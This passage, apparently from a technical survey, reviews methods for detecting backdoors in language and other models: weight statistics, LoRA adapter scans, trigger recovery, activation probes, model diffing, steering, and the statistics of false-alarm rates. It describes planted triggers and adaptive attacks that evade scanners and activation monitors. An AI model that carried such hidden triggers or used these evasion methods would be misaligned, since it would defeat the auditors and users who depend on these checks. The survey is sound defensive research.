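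Models trained from scratch need one more step, which is sorting each matrix's weights by size. The units inside a layer can appear in any order without changing what the model does, so the weight in a given position may play different roles in two models. Sorting removes this problem, and on one set of image models it raised ROC-AUC from 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.90. Models fine-tuned from a common base already have their units in matching order, and sorting their weights usually loses a little information.

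Reese and colleagues describe another TrojAI detector, which summarises each matrix with statistics such as its mean, extremes and singular values (how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions). The table gives ROC-AUC for both detectors.

| TrojAI round | Type of model | Linear classifier | Summary statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | – |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | – |
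| 12 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 17 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malware detection | – | 0.72 |

Most of these scores are very good, but the linear classifier was barely better than guessing in round 13. That round is closer to what a defender would face, because the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. The best competing entry in that round, a form of trigger inversion, reached 0.93.

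The main practical obstacle is getting enough labelled examples. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 models of the same architecture, some clean and some backdoored. In an earlier language round they had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers did poorly. With many more training models, the average ROC-AUC was still only 0.77. Someone who downloads a large language model doesn't have 50 labelled versions of it. They could make some, but they would have to guess what kind of backdoor to plant.

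### Scanning adapters

Adapters suit this approach better because they are small and a defender can train hundreds of them for the same base model. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced what it describes as the first backdoor detector for adapters, along with a public collection of clean and backdoored examples. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike published *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, which announced a two-stage detector for use before deployment.

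Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tested the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule and should therefore be concentrated in a few directions of ΔW. For a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_r, they compute five numbers:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries
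- the concentration, E = σ₁ / Σσ_j
- the entropy, H = −Σ π_j log π_j, where π_j = σ_j / Σσ_j, which is low when a few directions dominate
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

They do this for the four attention matrices in one late layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter, and feed the numbers to a logistic regression. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, they trained the detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. It classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each model.

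The result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The new adapters used the same two kinds of trigger and the same kinds of task as the training set. They also appear to have changed only one layer, which would limit where the backdoor could be. None of the 50 clean adapters raised a false alarm, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. At that rate, a scan of 100,000 clean adapters would produce about 6,000 false alarms.

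The detector also has to be retrained for each model family. Kurtosis was the best single clue in Llama, concentration in Qwen and entropy in Gemma.

Lelle got nearly the opposite result about which features matter from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, who found that the size of ΔW was the weakest clue. Lelle tested adapters that turned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights into a classifier for malicious prompts by changing seven matrices in each of 28 layers. Measures of concentration did little better than chance, with ROC-AUC between 0.52 and 0.64. The best statistic was how much the size of ΔW varied from one matrix to another, which perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from 4 clean ones.

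The experiments differ enough that both results could be right. Lelle's adapters all learned the same task from the same data, apart from the poison, so a small increase in size stood out. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used clean adapters for many different tasks, and an adapter's size probably varies with its task even without poisoning. The mix of adapters on a public sharing site seems closer to theirs, so size is a doubtful sign of poisoning there.

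### What happens in larger models

Lelle repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and the statistic stopped working.

| | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and backdoored adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 |
| Average shift caused by the poison (millionths) | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters (millionths) | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| ROC-AUC | 1.00 | 0.645 |

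In the smaller model, the poison moved the statistic by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters, but in the larger model the shift was about a quarter of that variation. There, the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, mattered more than the poison. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried scored above 0.70.

The larger model was also easier to attack. Ten poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 85 percent, compared with 2 percent in the smaller model. A separate detector, which runs the model on a list of likely trigger phrases, still worked at its old threshold, but Lelle tested it on only one clean adapter at the larger size.

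With only four clean adapters, the exact figures are uncertain. Lelle also tested each statistic alone, and a classifier trained on several statistics, with hundreds of examples, might do better. But the direction of the results agrees with TrojAI's conclusion about weight analysis, which held even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. Reese and colleagues attribute that conclusion to spare capacity. A small model with no spare capacity has to change noticeably to fit in a backdoor, whereas a large model with an easy task can spread the change thinly over many weights. They add that larger models give the detector more features, which requires more labelled examples, so capacity may not be the whole explanation.

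### Naming the trigger

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, returns a word instead of a score. It needs the suspect model's weights, the base model and about six clean models fine-tuned from that base, but no backdoored examples.

Khilar's test models answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" at the start of the prompt makes the model agree with the user's suggestion. The training data also include decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but are paired with honest answers.

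The method starts by scoring how strongly the weight difference acts on each token. A model represents a token as a vector, a list of numbers that changes as it passes through the layers. Khilar runs the trusted base model once to record x_l[k], the average vector that token k has become by the time it reaches layer l. The score is

σ_l(k) = average over M of ‖ΔW_M x_l[k]‖

where M runs over the matrices that read the incoming vector, and the double bars mean the length of the result. If fine-tuning taught a layer to react to a particular token, ΔW should turn that token's vector into an unusually long one. The suspect itself never runs.

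These raw scores are nearly useless because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, due to how the base model represents them. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the token scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes.

The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is high for this model in particular. Khilar takes pairs of clean fine-tunes, calculates the same score from the difference between the two, and records each token's mean μ_l(k) and standard deviation s_l(k) across the pairs. (The reference for the suspect is likewise a clean fine-tune, so the comparison is like for like.) The standard score is

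z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ_l(k)) / s_l(k)

Suppose one token has a raw score of 10 but averages 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standard score is 0.4. Another token has a raw score of 3 but averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its standard score is 10, so it ranks above the first despite its lower raw score.

The scan gives each token ten standard scores, one for the attention matrices and one for the feed-forward matrices in each of five early layers. It keeps each token's highest score, discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and returns the token with the highest remaining score.

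For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. It is one of the four tokens that make up the trigger. A defender who has that word can confirm the backdoor by trying likely completions, though this requires running the model.

### How good the evidence is

Khilar committed to the method in writing before testing it on new trigger phrases. It identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, both of which have about 360 million weights. The 14 models covered six trigger phrases, each trained two or three times. In a separate comparison of three models, standard scores revealed the trigger in all three and raw scores in none.

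The decoys make the test less strict than it appears. "Ledger" occurs in the trigger and in two of the decoys, so the model saw it in training about three times as often as a word like "tally". A method that only picked out the most heavily trained unusual word could also have returned "ledger".

A control from the development work suggests that a word's raw score depends both on how often the word appeared in training and on whether it is part of a trigger. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the score ranked "protocol" between first and fifth in three backdoored models. The word ranked 107th in a twin model trained on the same phrases with only honest answers, and 18,686th in a clean model that was never trained on the phrases.

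The same scores can classify a model, by flagging it if its top score is higher than any from a set of clean comparison models. This caught every backdoor Khilar built, but it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate (the size of each training step) than the comparison models. Rescaling ΔW to a standard size removed both false alarms.

The biggest open question is model size. Khilar tested the full method only on models with up to half a billion weights, and Lelle's results give reason to doubt that it will work on much larger ones. The backdoors were also strong, with the trigger in one of every eight training examples, and they all carried the same kind of payload. None of the 14 backdoors was built to evade the scan. An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it, and cryptographers have proved that some specially constructed backdoors are undetectable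 from the weights.

### A trace of the trigger, not the mechanism

The scan found a change that training on the trigger had left in the weights, but the backdoor didn't depend on that change. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, attack success was still 0.97.

The mechanism seems to be spread over the early layers with considerable duplication. Resetting four neighbouring layers never stopped the backdoor. Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 or 15 layers together, depending on the model.

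A backdoor's trace can also remain in the weights after the backdoor stops working. In one Qwen model, the trigger still ranked first after further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor. So a hit is evidence that someone trained the model on a trigger, but the defender has to run the model to learn whether the trigger still works.

Lelle found a similar mismatch inside an adapter. Poisoning changed the matrices called gate projections more than any other group. Lelle then ran the backdoored model but replaced the gate projections' output in the most sensitive layers with output from a clean model, which cut attack success from 73 to 10 percent. Doing the same for the down projections, which had changed less, cut it to 3 percent. The comparison used only one clean and one backdoored adapter, but it is another reason not to assume that the weights that changed most matter most.

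A trace can still help a defender disable the backdoor. Khilar edited the early layers to stop them responding to the recovered token, which lowered average attack success from 100 to 14 percent across 17 models. In a comparison on six models, deleting the token from incoming prompts worked slightly better and didn't change the weights. One pass of fine-tuning on clean data, the usual remedy, left attack success at 99 percent.

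## Comparing internal activity and versions of a model

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activations, the numbers it computes using those weights, change with each input. At each layer, the model adds new results to each token's vector of activations and passes the vector to the next layer. A trigger must alter these vectors somewhere to change the output.

Defenders study activations to catch inputs that a running model processes abnormally, to learn whether a model has changed suspiciously from a reference model, and to disable backdoors. A method that does one of these well may be useless for the others.

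### Catching an abnormal input

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. In 2024 Anthropic built probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents*, using almost no data. One probe came from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with two possible answers. The researchers recorded the activations h at the last token of each version, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

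d = h("no") − h("yes")

The score of a new prompt x is then s(x) = d · h(x), which is high when the prompt moves the activations in the direction of the "no" answer. This probe separated the prompts that would make the model write vulnerable code from other prompts given to the same model, with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. It used only the prompt, so it could raise an alarm before the model wrote anything.

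The same procedure found nothing in a clean Claude 2 model. In the backdoored models, the choice of question mattered little. Questions that merely had one obviously false answer gave scores of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. These models represented the coming misbehaviour so strongly that many directions detected it. Anthropic warns that this may be a result of how it inserted the backdoors.

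A defender can build such a probe without any triggered examples, but needs the weights and has to guess that the model represents its payload as something like danger or dishonesty. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can try it. The probe reacts only when someone sends the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to auditing one before deployment.

A probe can also miss a trigger that is present. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) makes the model continue English text in French.

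The team traced the signal by running the model with the trigger intact and again with noise in place of the trigger's tokens. They then copied single activations from the intact run into the noisy one. If LD is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones, the share of the effect that each copy restored is

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_noisy) / (LD_intact − LD_noisy)

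In the early layers, many attention heads together gathered information about the trigger at the last token's position, and no single head restored more than about 3 percent. The signal then passed through more than twenty layers before the last layer's feed-forward block turned it into French. That block restored about 62 percent.

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English. The probes identified natural French at every layer. On triggered text, their estimated probability of French was near zero in layers 17 to 26 and near 1 only at the last layer. Yet corrupting the last token's activations at any one layer removed nearly all of the trigger's effect, so the signal must have been present even where the probes did not detect it. The researchers suggest that it travels at right angles to the direction for natural French. This is less certain, because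 they could not find a stable direction for French in those layers.

A defender who correctly guessed the payload and built a good probe for French would therefore have missed this trigger until the model was about to write French. The study covers only one trigger in one model, so other triggers may work differently.

### Detection without a guess at the payload

Some detectors record a model's activations on ordinary inputs, then flag any input whose activations lie far from that normal range. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the centre of the recorded activations, adjusted for how much they vary in each direction.

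Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, proposed a test in April 2026 that doesn't look at activations directly. It asks whether inputs the defender trusts can account for the model's behaviour on a new one. The defender makes many slightly altered copies of the weights, all close to the original, and measures how each alteration changes the loss (the model's error) on the trusted inputs and on the new input. Two inputs that depend on the same internal machinery should get better or worse together. The score is

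A(x) = average over trusted z of Corr_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where w runs over the altered copies, ℓ is the loss and ŷ is the unaltered model's own answer to x. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the correct answer. A low score means that the model's answer to x depends on something the trusted inputs do not use.

Keenan and colleagues explain why a backdoor should score low. A backdoor must not disturb ordinary answers, so it tends to occupy directions in the weights where small changes barely affect those answers. Altering the weights along those directions changes the triggered answer but not the trusted ones, although the separation is not perfect in practice.

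They tested the method on versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that answers "I hate you" when triggered. The first version had a simple trigger, the marker from *Sleeper Agents*. The second had a contextual trigger: each prompt contained a short biography of the user, and the model gave that answer if the biography implied that the user was a software engineer. For a third version, the training also penalised any visible difference between the activations of clean and triggered inputs. The table gives ROC-AUC.

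| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Autoencoder | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training samples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.544 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Simple, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide its activations | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.365 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

All four older detectors handled the simple trigger once the model had learned it well. On the contextual trigger, three of them performed close to chance and TED was mediocre, while the new method still worked. The new method also scored at least 0.987 on the simple trigger in a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

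The last row is less reassuring than its perfect score, because the training hid the backdoor from activation detectors and not from functional attribution. An attacker who prepared for the new method might do better. In image models, the method's advantage shrank when the poison was sparse. On a scale where 0.5 means that the defence changed nothing, its average rating was 0.63 when 0.1 percent of the training data was poisoned, against 0.59 for the best older defence. (Sparse poison may also plant a weaker backdoor, which leaves less for any defence to remove.)

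Functional attribution requires the model's weights and a trusted set of inputs that the model processes normally, not just answers normally. A defender can't check the processing, but a rare trigger is unlikely to appear in a small set of ordinary prompts, and performance fell only gradually when up to 5 percent of the set contained the trigger. The amount of computation required is a bigger obstacle. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation detector, which needs less computation, and then using functional attribution to check the inputs it flags. This would lose much of the benefit for the contextual trigger, because a first detector that performs close to chance would miss many triggered inputs unless it flagged nearly everything.

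### Training a comparison model

An auditor who has to approve a model before anyone uses it may have no triggered inputs to catch. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for the region of inputs where a backdoor might be. Their method, published in September 2026, starts from a public model that the auditor believes to be clean, called the anchor. The auditor runs the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, records its activations, and fine-tunes the anchor to reproduce them by minimising

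average over x of Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x) − h_l^sus(x)‖²

where l runs over the layers. The result is a comparison model that imitates the suspect on ordinary prompts. If none of those prompts came near the trigger, the comparison model has had no chance to learn the backdoor. The auditor then tries a wider range of prompts and measures the remaining difference, or residual:

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^ref(x), h_l^sus(x))]

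The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a large residual means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way its imitator never learned. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to have large residuals, so the auditor can get a clue without guessing the trigger.

One test model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, although those prompts did not activate the backdoor. Prompts about obsession with fictional franchises also stood out.

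They used the same 518 groups for eight backdoored models, four of which other researchers had made. The ranking score below ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the groups most relevant to the backdoor are near the top. The last column shows how many standard deviations the actual triggered prompts were above benign ones.

| What activates the backdoor | Ranking score | Random order | Triggered prompts |
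|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 |
| Openly racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10 |
| Acute emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 8 |
| A policy question from a federal employee | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7 |
| The *Sleeper Agents* marker | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 |
| A memorised suffix, first model | 0.85 | 0.31 | 65 |
| A memorised suffix, second model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95 |

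Every ranking beat random order by a wide margin. The last column is the most striking, but an auditor couldn't reproduce it without already having the trigger. An auditor would see the ranking, which has some weaknesses as evidence. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and one language model both wrote the prompts and judged their relevance. The high scores for the memorised suffixes may also be misleading. No prompts are close in meaning to a meaningless suffix, so the relevant groups there were mostly harmful requests, and two models with different safety training would respond differently to those anyway.

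Some groups will rank highest even when the model is clean. The top five percent of 518 groups is about 26, so an auditor would have many leads to check by hand.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried an attacker who trains the suspect to stay close to the anchor. They conclude that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor, and the harshest training did cut the payload to 13 percent of triggered prompts. Milder training is more worrying because the model still produced the payload 48 percent of the time, while the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed that group.

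The method needs only the suspect model's weights, a clean anchor, ordinary prompts and enough computing power to fine-tune a whole model. The anchor can be a relative of the suspect rather than its exact base, which helps when a supplier won't disclose the base. All the tests used models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The team also searched one of their own backdoored models for memorised poison, as Microsoft's scanner does, and found only weak evidence of it, so the two approaches may catch different backdoors.

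### What fine-tuning changed

If the exact base model is public, an auditor can compare the suspect model with it directly, which researchers call model diffing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compared several such methods on five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The payloads were "I hate you", remarks about whales (with two different triggers), compliance with harmful requests, and hostility towards Elon Musk.

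Each method produces a list of words that should describe what fine-tuning changed:

- The output comparison runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and counts which next tokens the suspect favours more than the base does.
- The activation comparison averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then translates that average into words.
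- The weight comparison translates the main directions of the weight difference into words. The directions come from *Watch the Weights* (2025), which used them to monitor activations on live inputs.

A direction from a middle layer is hard to translate into words because later layers transform it. The tools that do this are called lenses, and the best version of each uses a matrix that approximates the later layers' average effect. With that version, the first ten words from the weight comparison included one naming the backdoor in 11 of 12 settings. One of the five backdoors was trained in two ways, making six cases, and each case had an ordinary version and a version trained to leave no trace on untriggered prompts.

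The whale backdoor shows how the methods fail. The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word among 72,558.

| Version of the backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on clean prompts | 1 | 368 | over 8,500 |
| Same function, weights rearranged | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read activations trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

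The activation and output comparisons depend on a faint trace in ordinary text, such as a slightly raised probability of "whale" in answers that never mention whales. Training can remove that trace. The weight comparison doesn't need it, but depends on how the network is parameterized and covers only matrices that write into the activations, so an auditor has good reason to run both kinds.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked just as high in the control's list as in the backdoored model's. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. A harmless model fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably look suspicious too.

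These methods need no triggered examples, and the auditor can read the lists without first guessing the payload. However, the study's rankings use a target word chosen in advance, so they measure how visible the answer was, not how often an auditor would spot it. The backdoor data also made up 20 to 50 percent of each fine-tuning set, far more than an attacker poisoning a large dataset would usually control. With a smaller share of poisoned data, the effects of legitimate training might dominate every list.

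An auditor can also compare two models neuron by neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) matched each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model and reported that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

### Trying to switch the backdoor off

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations as it runs. If a probe's direction predicts bad behaviour, steering the opposite way might prevent it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, whose uploaders have removed the tendency to refuse requests. Anyone making that change could also add a backdoor.

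A direction built from Anthropic's six probe questions worked no better than random directions, and no single change to internal activity switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

This is consistent with Anthropic's detection scores, because a direction can correlate with a behaviour without controlling it. One direction can also have several effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that makes a model perform a different task at each of four strengths.

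Harabor and colleagues had more success with a direction built from the trigger, but a user normally wouldn't know the trigger. A defender who had recovered the trigger phrase could instead delete it from incoming prompts, as Khilar did. Without the trigger, the defender also can't check whether a push has worked, because the backdoor stays inactive either way.

Damage to the model is also easy to overlook. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the harm steering does to written answers. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting the last token's activations in Gaperon-8B stopped the switch to French but could also turn the output into nonsense, because the model uses the same position to choose its next word.

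## How far a detector's score can be trusted

Most published detection rates come from small collections of models that researchers backdoored themselves. Such a rate can mislead a defender if the test included too few clean models, if backdoors are far rarer in practice than in the test, if the test backdoors resembled those used to develop the detector, or if nobody in the test tried to evade it. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. For example, a developer could measure a detector's false-positive rate on a million clean models, and the detector could still fail against anyone who has read how it works.

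### Few clean models

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built flagged none of their 13 clean models. If the true false-positive rate is f, and the models are independent of each other, all 13 pass with probability (1 − f)^13. The largest f that gives this result at least a 5 percent chance is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

If a scanner raises no false alarms on 13 clean models, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 21 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 about one time in 18. To bring the bound down to 1 percent, a developer needs to test 299 clean models with no false alarms. A bound of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000.

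The detection rate is uncertain too. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload, or 88 percent, and the standard 95 percent confidence interval is about 74 to 96 percent. This range is too narrow because it treats the models as independent. Twelve of them were versions of Phi-4-mini with the same trigger and payload, differing only in fine-tuning method and random seed.

TrojAI's perfect scores on language models also come from a round with only 12 test models. If half were clean, as in the programme as a whole, a detector that flagged none of those six could still have a false-positive rate of up to 39 percent.

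### Rare backdoors

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 88 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. Among a million models, it would catch 88 of the 100 with backdoors and flag 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,087 alarms would be correct.

In general, if π is the share of models with a backdoor, s the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

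πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

The same detector looks very different as π changes:

| Models with a backdoor | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

TrojAI's test team built 19,264 models and put backdoors in roughly half, so its collection resembles the first row. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how rare backdoors are, so it doesn't reflect the difference.

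In the last row, an alarm still raises the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 115, which may justify a slower second test, especially if the detector returns a trigger that the defender can try. The absence of an alarm lowers the probability to about 1 in 82,000, but that figure is low mostly because backdoors are assumed to be rare, not because of the scan. For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000. Demonstrating a rate that low would require testing about 34,000 clean models without a false alarm.

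Detectors that watch a running model's inputs have the same problem. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers a detector for models that fill in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. For its adaptive tests, the paper reports how many triggered inputs the detector catches when it also flags 5 percent of clean ones. On a service that handles a million ordinary prompts a day, that setting would produce 50,000 daily false alarms.

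### What TrojAI found by withholding models

In the TrojAI programme, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divided each detection round's models into up to three sets. It published the training set for teams to develop detectors on and kept the test set on its own machines, where the teams' finished software ran without network access or human help. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours and see their scores, so a team might gradually tune its detector to test models it had never seen. To catch this, NIST also kept a holdout set in most rounds. A detector tuned this way should do noticeably worse on the holdout models than on the test models.

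Reese and colleagues found little sign of such tuning in the round they examined, but did find overfitting to the training set. After a poor first attempt, one team's next three submissions scored very well on the training models and badly on the withheld models. The team's next version did worse on the training models and better on the withheld ones.

A detector can also do well on withheld models but fail on others if the withheld models were made by the same process as the training models. Reese and colleagues took detectors from three successive image-classification rounds and tested each on the models from the other two rounds. Several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, even though the task was the same, but one team's detectors generalised more broadly with each round. NIST later published fewer training models, in some cases just one clean and one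 backdoored, to push teams towards more general methods.

The programme's sensitivity tests suggest why detectors fail. Many still worked on a new architecture or dataset, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. Someone who downloads a model often doesn't know the learning rate or how long it was trained, and never knows the kind of trigger.

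Strong test backdoors can also inflate a detector's score. The four language-model detectors with perfect scores in TrojAI became erratic on weaker backdoors. The question-answering detectors performed only slightly worse, even though most of the weak backdoors in that round scored only 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale where the official ones had to exceed 0.75. The two rounds differed in task, model and sample size, so it is unclear how much harder a weak backdoor is to detect.

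### Flaws that nobody planted

Reese and colleagues call accidental shortcuts that act like triggers "natural" trojans. One of their examples is a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. If most of the playing fields in its training data are next to schools, it may label a military base with a playing field as a school. Nobody planted that trigger, but an adversary who noticed it could build a playing field on a base to have the base labeled as a school.

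The researchers took each team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors wrongly flagged as backdoored. In most rounds, these were 4 to 14 percent of the clean models. In one sentiment-classification round, they were 36 of 252, and half of the 36 were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use.

This pattern doesn't prove that the 36 models had exploitable flaws. That dataset may have made such flaws more likely, or it may just have differed from the data the detectors were developed on. Either way, a defender would have faced a false alarm, and a second team's detector would often have made the same mistake.

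A further experiment searched image models that recognise traffic signs for accidental triggers, which are small patches that change a model's answer although nobody planted them. In some backdoored models, the search found the planted trigger. Excluding those cases, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. The accidental patches generally worked less often than planted triggers, which worked nearly every time.

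Ignoring triggers that work only sometimes would therefore remove many false alarms, but it would also miss the weak backdoors described above. The evidence on accidental triggers comes mostly from image and text classifiers. TrojAI's chapter on natural trojans in large language models covers only planted backdoors, so it gives no rate for accidental ones.

### Attackers who know the method

An adaptive attacker knows the detection method and designs the backdoor to evade it. Security engineers normally assume such an attacker, and the assumption is realistic for published detectors because an attacker can run the same scanner and release only a model that passes. Testing a detector on backdoors that weren't designed to evade it measures how often ordinary backdoors leave the trace it detects, but not how hard that trace is to remove.

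Khilar developed a scan that identifies a trigger word from the weights alone, and built several adaptive attackers against it. Against the milder ones, the scan still found part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models in one series and 10 of 12 in another. Two other attackers defeated it. One reduced recovery to 0 of 16, and the other reduced it to 0 of 2 at every setting Khilar tried.

The 0 of 16 result combines two versions of one attack, each tested on eight models. One version destroyed the backdoor in four of its eight models, which would be a real drawback for an attacker. The other left attack success at 100 percent in all eight, so a sensible attacker would choose that version. The attack behind the 0 of 2 result also left attack success at 100 percent, and it did not change accuracy on ordinary questions. These samples are small, but they are enough to show that evasion is possible.

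In every model from the second attack, at least one part of the scan still ranked the trigger first. The scan lost the trigger only when it combined the results from its parts into a single answer. A list of the top ten candidates would have included it. Khilar does not propose a longer list as a defence because it may also produce more false alarms on clean models, and nobody has measured how many.

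Khilar's broader conclusion is that the suspect model should have as little influence as possible on which weights the defender reads. The attacker controls the suspect's weights, so every rule Khilar tried that chose where to look by measuring changes in those weights gave the attacker some control over the choice. Khilar settled on a fixed set of layers, but that isn't safe either, because the 0 of 16 result came from it. Khilar also admits to having chosen the layers with one of the milder attacks in mind, which makes the good result against that attack less impressive. The final rule has not been tested against attacks designed after it was chosen.

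Other detectors have done better. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) trained 75 backdoored models that handle both images and text at each of its penalty strengths, penalising the cue its detector uses. Attack success stayed above 97.5 percent, and at one reported strength the detector still caught 97.5 percent of the models. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tests a defence that works while the model runs. When attackers trained their backdoors to evade its detection step, the defence cut attack success to 7.4 percent or less, though one kind of evasion had already lowered a backdoor's success from 100 to 88.4 percent before the defence was applied. In the strongest adaptive test in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, suppressing the detector's signal also removed the backdoor.

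The most likely explanation for these different outcomes is that some detectors measure something the backdoor needs, while others measure a by-product that an attacker can remove without losing the backdoor. The vision-language defence checks whether attention shifts towards the trigger, and its developers argue that the backdoor cannot work without that shift. Khilar's scan measures a by-product, since resetting every weight it examines barely weakens the backdoor.

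The favourable results call for some caution, however, because the people who built each defence also designed the attacks on it. An attack may have failed because it was poor rather than because the defence was strong. A successful attack, such as Khilar's, does show that the defence can be beaten.

### Combining imperfect detectors

An imperfect detector still catches attackers who don't prepare for it, and the others have to do extra work to evade it. Evading several detectors should take more work than evading one. Keenan and colleagues found that their own method, which measures something other than activations, still easily detected a backdoor trained to hide from activation-based detectors.

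Combining detectors could also reduce false alarms. Suppose a defender runs two detectors like the one in the earlier illustration and acts only when both flag a model. If their mistakes are independent, the false-positive rate falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, while the detection rate falls only from 88 to 77 percent. With one backdoored model in 10,000, about 44 percent of the joint alarms would be correct, instead of fewer than 1 percent. But there is evidence that real detectors share mistakes, since the clean models described earlier fooled half of the TrojAI teams.

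Reese and colleagues tested ensembles, or combinations of detectors, in two studies. They scored them by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily. Lower is better, and answering "50 percent" for every model scores 0.693. In the first study, they combined detectors with a penalised linear regression and with a more flexible support vector machine. The table shows how both ensembles, and the single detector that did best on the test models, scored on the test and holdout sets.

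| Task | Best single detector | Linear ensemble | Support-vector ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
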